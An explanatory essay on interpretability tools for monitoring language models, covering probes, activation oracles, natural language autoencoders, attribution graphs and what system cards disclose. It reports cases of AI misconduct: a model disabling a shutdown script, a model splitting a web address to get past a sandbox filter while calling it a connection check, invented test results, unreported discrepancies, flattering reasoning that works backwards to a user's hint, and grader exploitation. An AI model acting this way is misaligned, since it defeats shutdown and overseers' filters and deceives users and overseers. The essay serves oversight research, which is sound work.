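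Sometimes even a state reading is unnecessary. Neel Nanda's team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its chain of thought suggested that the cause was a conflict between the shutdown and an instruction to finish some maths problems. Once the prompt gave shutdown priority, the model always complied. Nanda doubts that anyone will understand models well enough to give robust guarantees, according to *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*.

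Google DeepMind has also used probes in a commercial product. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from the states at one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their chosen probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that reads each request. The table compares it with a simple linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as the monitor:

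| | Simple probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The simple probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt belong to an attack. If those 100 score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The chosen probe averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, which here is 5. However, one probe that relied on single high-scoring tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

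Letting the probe decide the clear cases and passing the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash worked best. The combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues warn that determined attackers can still get past all of these monitors.

Fixing the failure on long prompts required understanding the probe's arithmetic but not Gemini's, which supports the pragmatic case. But the task suited a probe, because experts could label each training prompt as an attack or a harmless question by reading it. Nobody can label a large collection of states by whether the model intends to deceive. Even an accurate probe supports only the claim that information is present. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) likewise treats a probe's advantage over a monitor that can't see inside the model as predictive value, not as evidence of a causal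 state.

### Models that describe activations

A researcher can use a probe to answer one question, which has to be chosen before training. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's states as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), each oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads. It was trained on about a million examples, using states from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the model, and tested on states from the halfway point. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took only ten GPU hours.

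Some newer oracles receive more states. The one in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives those from every layer, for up to 2,048 tokens. This removes the risk of choosing the wrong layer, but the oracle still receives only each layer's output, not the computation that produced it.

An oracle's answers are hard to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the states and answer from that. If the text says a user wants to hide a loss from an auditor, an oracle that reports concealment may have found only what a reader could learn from the text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Fine-tuning can also make an oracle unable to detect particular concepts, according to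 *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), so its failure to mention a concept may be a result of its own training.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool in the Mythos Preview case, needs no questions. One language model, V, turns a state h into a short description, and another, R, tries to rebuild h from the description alone. Training minimises

loss = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained read one layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, and explain 60–80% of the variance. Their descriptions contain false statements about the text at a substantial rate. Statements about the text's general theme are more reliable than specific details, and a statement that recurs at several tokens is more likely to be true. These checks cover only statements about the text, because there is no record of what the model was representing internally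 to check other statements against.

### Why the cause of a signal matters

A reading can show that a number is present in the states without showing where it came from, and sometimes the number's origin determines whether the model's explanation is honest. Lindsey and colleagues compared attribution graphs for three examples of Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning. In one, the graph showed the model calculating the square root of 0.64 as 0.8. In the other two, the model had to multiply cos(23423) by 5 and round down, which it couldn't do without a calculator. When it had no hint, it wrote down a value for the cosine, but the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

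In the last case, the user mentioned having got 4. Haiku then wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In the graph, this value came from the user's 4 and from the multiplication by 5 that was still to come, so the model had worked backwards to a number that would give the user's answer. (The cosine is really about 0.755, which makes the correct answer 3.)

A state reading taken just before Haiku wrote 0.8 could have found that number in both the honest calculation and the one that worked backwards. The graph also gives a developer a prediction to test, which even a very accurate probe for wrong answers does not. If the value comes from the hint, a hint of 3 should push the stated cosine towards 0.6, and removing the hint should remove the effect.

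The cause can also change what a developer should fix. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Some of the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with the earlier answer influencing the output more strongly than the tool's result. Other descriptions referred to deception, but only at the answer itself, so they don't show that the model had planned to mislead the user. The problem seems to have been that the model relied on its own arithmetic and didn't report the conflict.

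Lindsey and colleagues also traced computation in the model mentioned earlier, which other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in its grading system, including a preference for poems that mention poetry. When the model ended a poem on another subject with a verse about poetry, features representing the biases contributed to that verse, and suppressing them removed it, which connects the hidden goal to a specific behaviour.

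However, finding such a goal may not require a graph. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model with the same kind of hidden goal. Agents with an NLA found the root cause more often than those using other methods, and could do so without the data that had produced the goal.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that, in the audit of Sonnet 4.5, several directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but not all of them increased its misbehaviour. This makes it hard to tell whether the 8% reflects what the model would do if it believed the situation was real or is a side effect of changing its states. An explanation of how that belief affects the model's decision would help to distinguish the two.

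*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more broadly that research judged only against simpler methods will produce better scores and little understanding. It also notes that one can't trace which part of a state led to an NLA's description. The pragmatic position seems right for a monitor whose errors people can keep measuring on realistic, labelled examples. When no such examples exist, as with a model that hides its intentions, people need another reason to expect the signal to persist, and the best would be knowing what produces it.

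### What the system cards report

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on capabilities and safety, with each major model. Its recent cards use state readings much more than circuit tracing. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, reports that for Mythos Preview, in April 2026, researchers used gradients and an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model to find the features that mattered.

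For Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic ran probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and awareness of being tested on every transcript for most of the later training, but never trained the model directly on the probes' scores. An AI investigator then examined the most worrying transcripts with an NLA. In one, the model was not allowed to access the internet directly, and split a web address into fragments to get it past a filter. Its written reasoning described this as a connection check, while the NLA output described it as a trick to bypass the filter.

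A probe for "feeling bored" flagged another transcript, in which the model had found the finished solution to its coding task and used it without telling the user. The flag was useful, but the probe's label did not describe what had triggered it. Different measures of whether the model thought it was being tested also agreed only weakly with one another. Anthropic warned that NLA descriptions are not reliable readouts of the model's thoughts. It judged the overall risk from misalignment to be very low and found no reason to think that awareness of graders was significantly harming the model's alignment.

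Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, again used an NLA, this time on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. All the states came from an early version of the model. The investigation found cases where the model invented test results while its states represented them as invented, and others where it represented the user as having approved something the user hadn't. Anthropic didn't consider any of these patterns a sign of significant misalignment. It did raise its assessment of the overall risk from "very low" to "low", but because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, not because of anything it found in the states.

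The newest models make such assessments harder. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and the related model Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic lists interpretability as one of several kinds of evidence for its view that the risk is low.

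Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro also briefly discusses what DeepMind's interpretability team found in training transcripts, including some awareness by the model that it was being tested. The team relied on the transcripts themselves, which again fits its preference for simple methods.

### Why a negative finding is the hardest to support

Anthropic's conclusions about these patterns cover only what its investigators found. The claim that none of the findings is alarming is much weaker than the claim that the model has no alarming reasoning. No single experiment can show that a model never reasons in a certain way, although one successful intervention can show that it uses some information.

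In the Mythos 5 investigation, SAEs missed awareness of graders that both NLAs and probes detected in certain coding tasks. Anthropic suspects that the SAEs lacked the right features or that its method of interpreting them was inadequate. If it had used only SAEs, it might have concluded that the model was unaware of graders.

The choice of positions also matters. The researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens per transcript to measure awareness of graders, and on 300 to measure awareness of tests. That works well for estimating how common something is. But a thought may be visible at only one token, as Haiku's planned rhyme was visible only at the line break. If that token is one of 2,000, a sample of 50 has a 2.5% chance of including it, and a sample of 300 has a 15% chance.

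How much a negative result should reassure anyone depends on the chance, s, that the search would have found the reasoning if it existed. If p is the probability one gave it beforehand, and the search never raises false alarms, then

probability after finding nothing = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

If p = 10% and a search finds nothing, the probability that the reasoning is present falls to 1.1% when the search would detect it 90% of the time (s = 90%). It falls to 5.3% when s = 50%, and stays at 10% when the search can't detect the reasoning at all. A graph's completeness score isn't an estimate of s, because it describes only one prompt's graph.

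Researchers can estimate s by training models to have known hidden goals and counting how often investigators find them. The estimate may be too high, since a goal trained in deliberately could be easier to find than one that arose by itself. It also provides little information about reasoning the search doesn't cover, such as reasoning in silent features or unread layers.

### What a report should disclose

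A reader can't judge a finding about a model's internals without knowing how much of the model the researchers examined. The table shows what the NLA study and the sections on model internals in two of Anthropic's system cards disclose:

| | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer read | Two-thirds of the way through | Not stated for the probes or NLA | Not stated |
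| Positions | 50 random response tokens per transcript when measuring awareness of tests | 50 or 300 random tokens when measuring awareness of graders or tests | Examples only |
| Variance unexplained | 20–40% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Circuit tracing | A graph for the 491 case | None reported | None reported |
| Interventions | Edited descriptions, converted back into states | Steering at all layers | None reported |

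Because of the missing entries, someone who reads only the cards can't tell whether the probes covered one layer or many, or how much of each state the NLA failed to capture. The omissions don't mean that the work was poor, and Anthropic may have used the same settings as in the published NLA study.

Researchers who report circuits should also say whether they explained the attention patterns or held them fixed, and what share of influence comes from error nodes. For interventions, they should report the strength, the controls and the failed attempts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this for their rhyme experiment, in which editing the NLA's description from "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the rhyme only about half the time.

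The most useful addition to a negative finding would be the detection rate on known cases. Suppose a developer applied an NLA at one layer to every token of 1,000 transcripts and reported finding no plans to mislead a grader. If the developer also reported that the same procedure had found 16 of 20 such plans in models trained to make them, a reader would know that the search covered only one layer and can miss a fifth of the plans even in those models.
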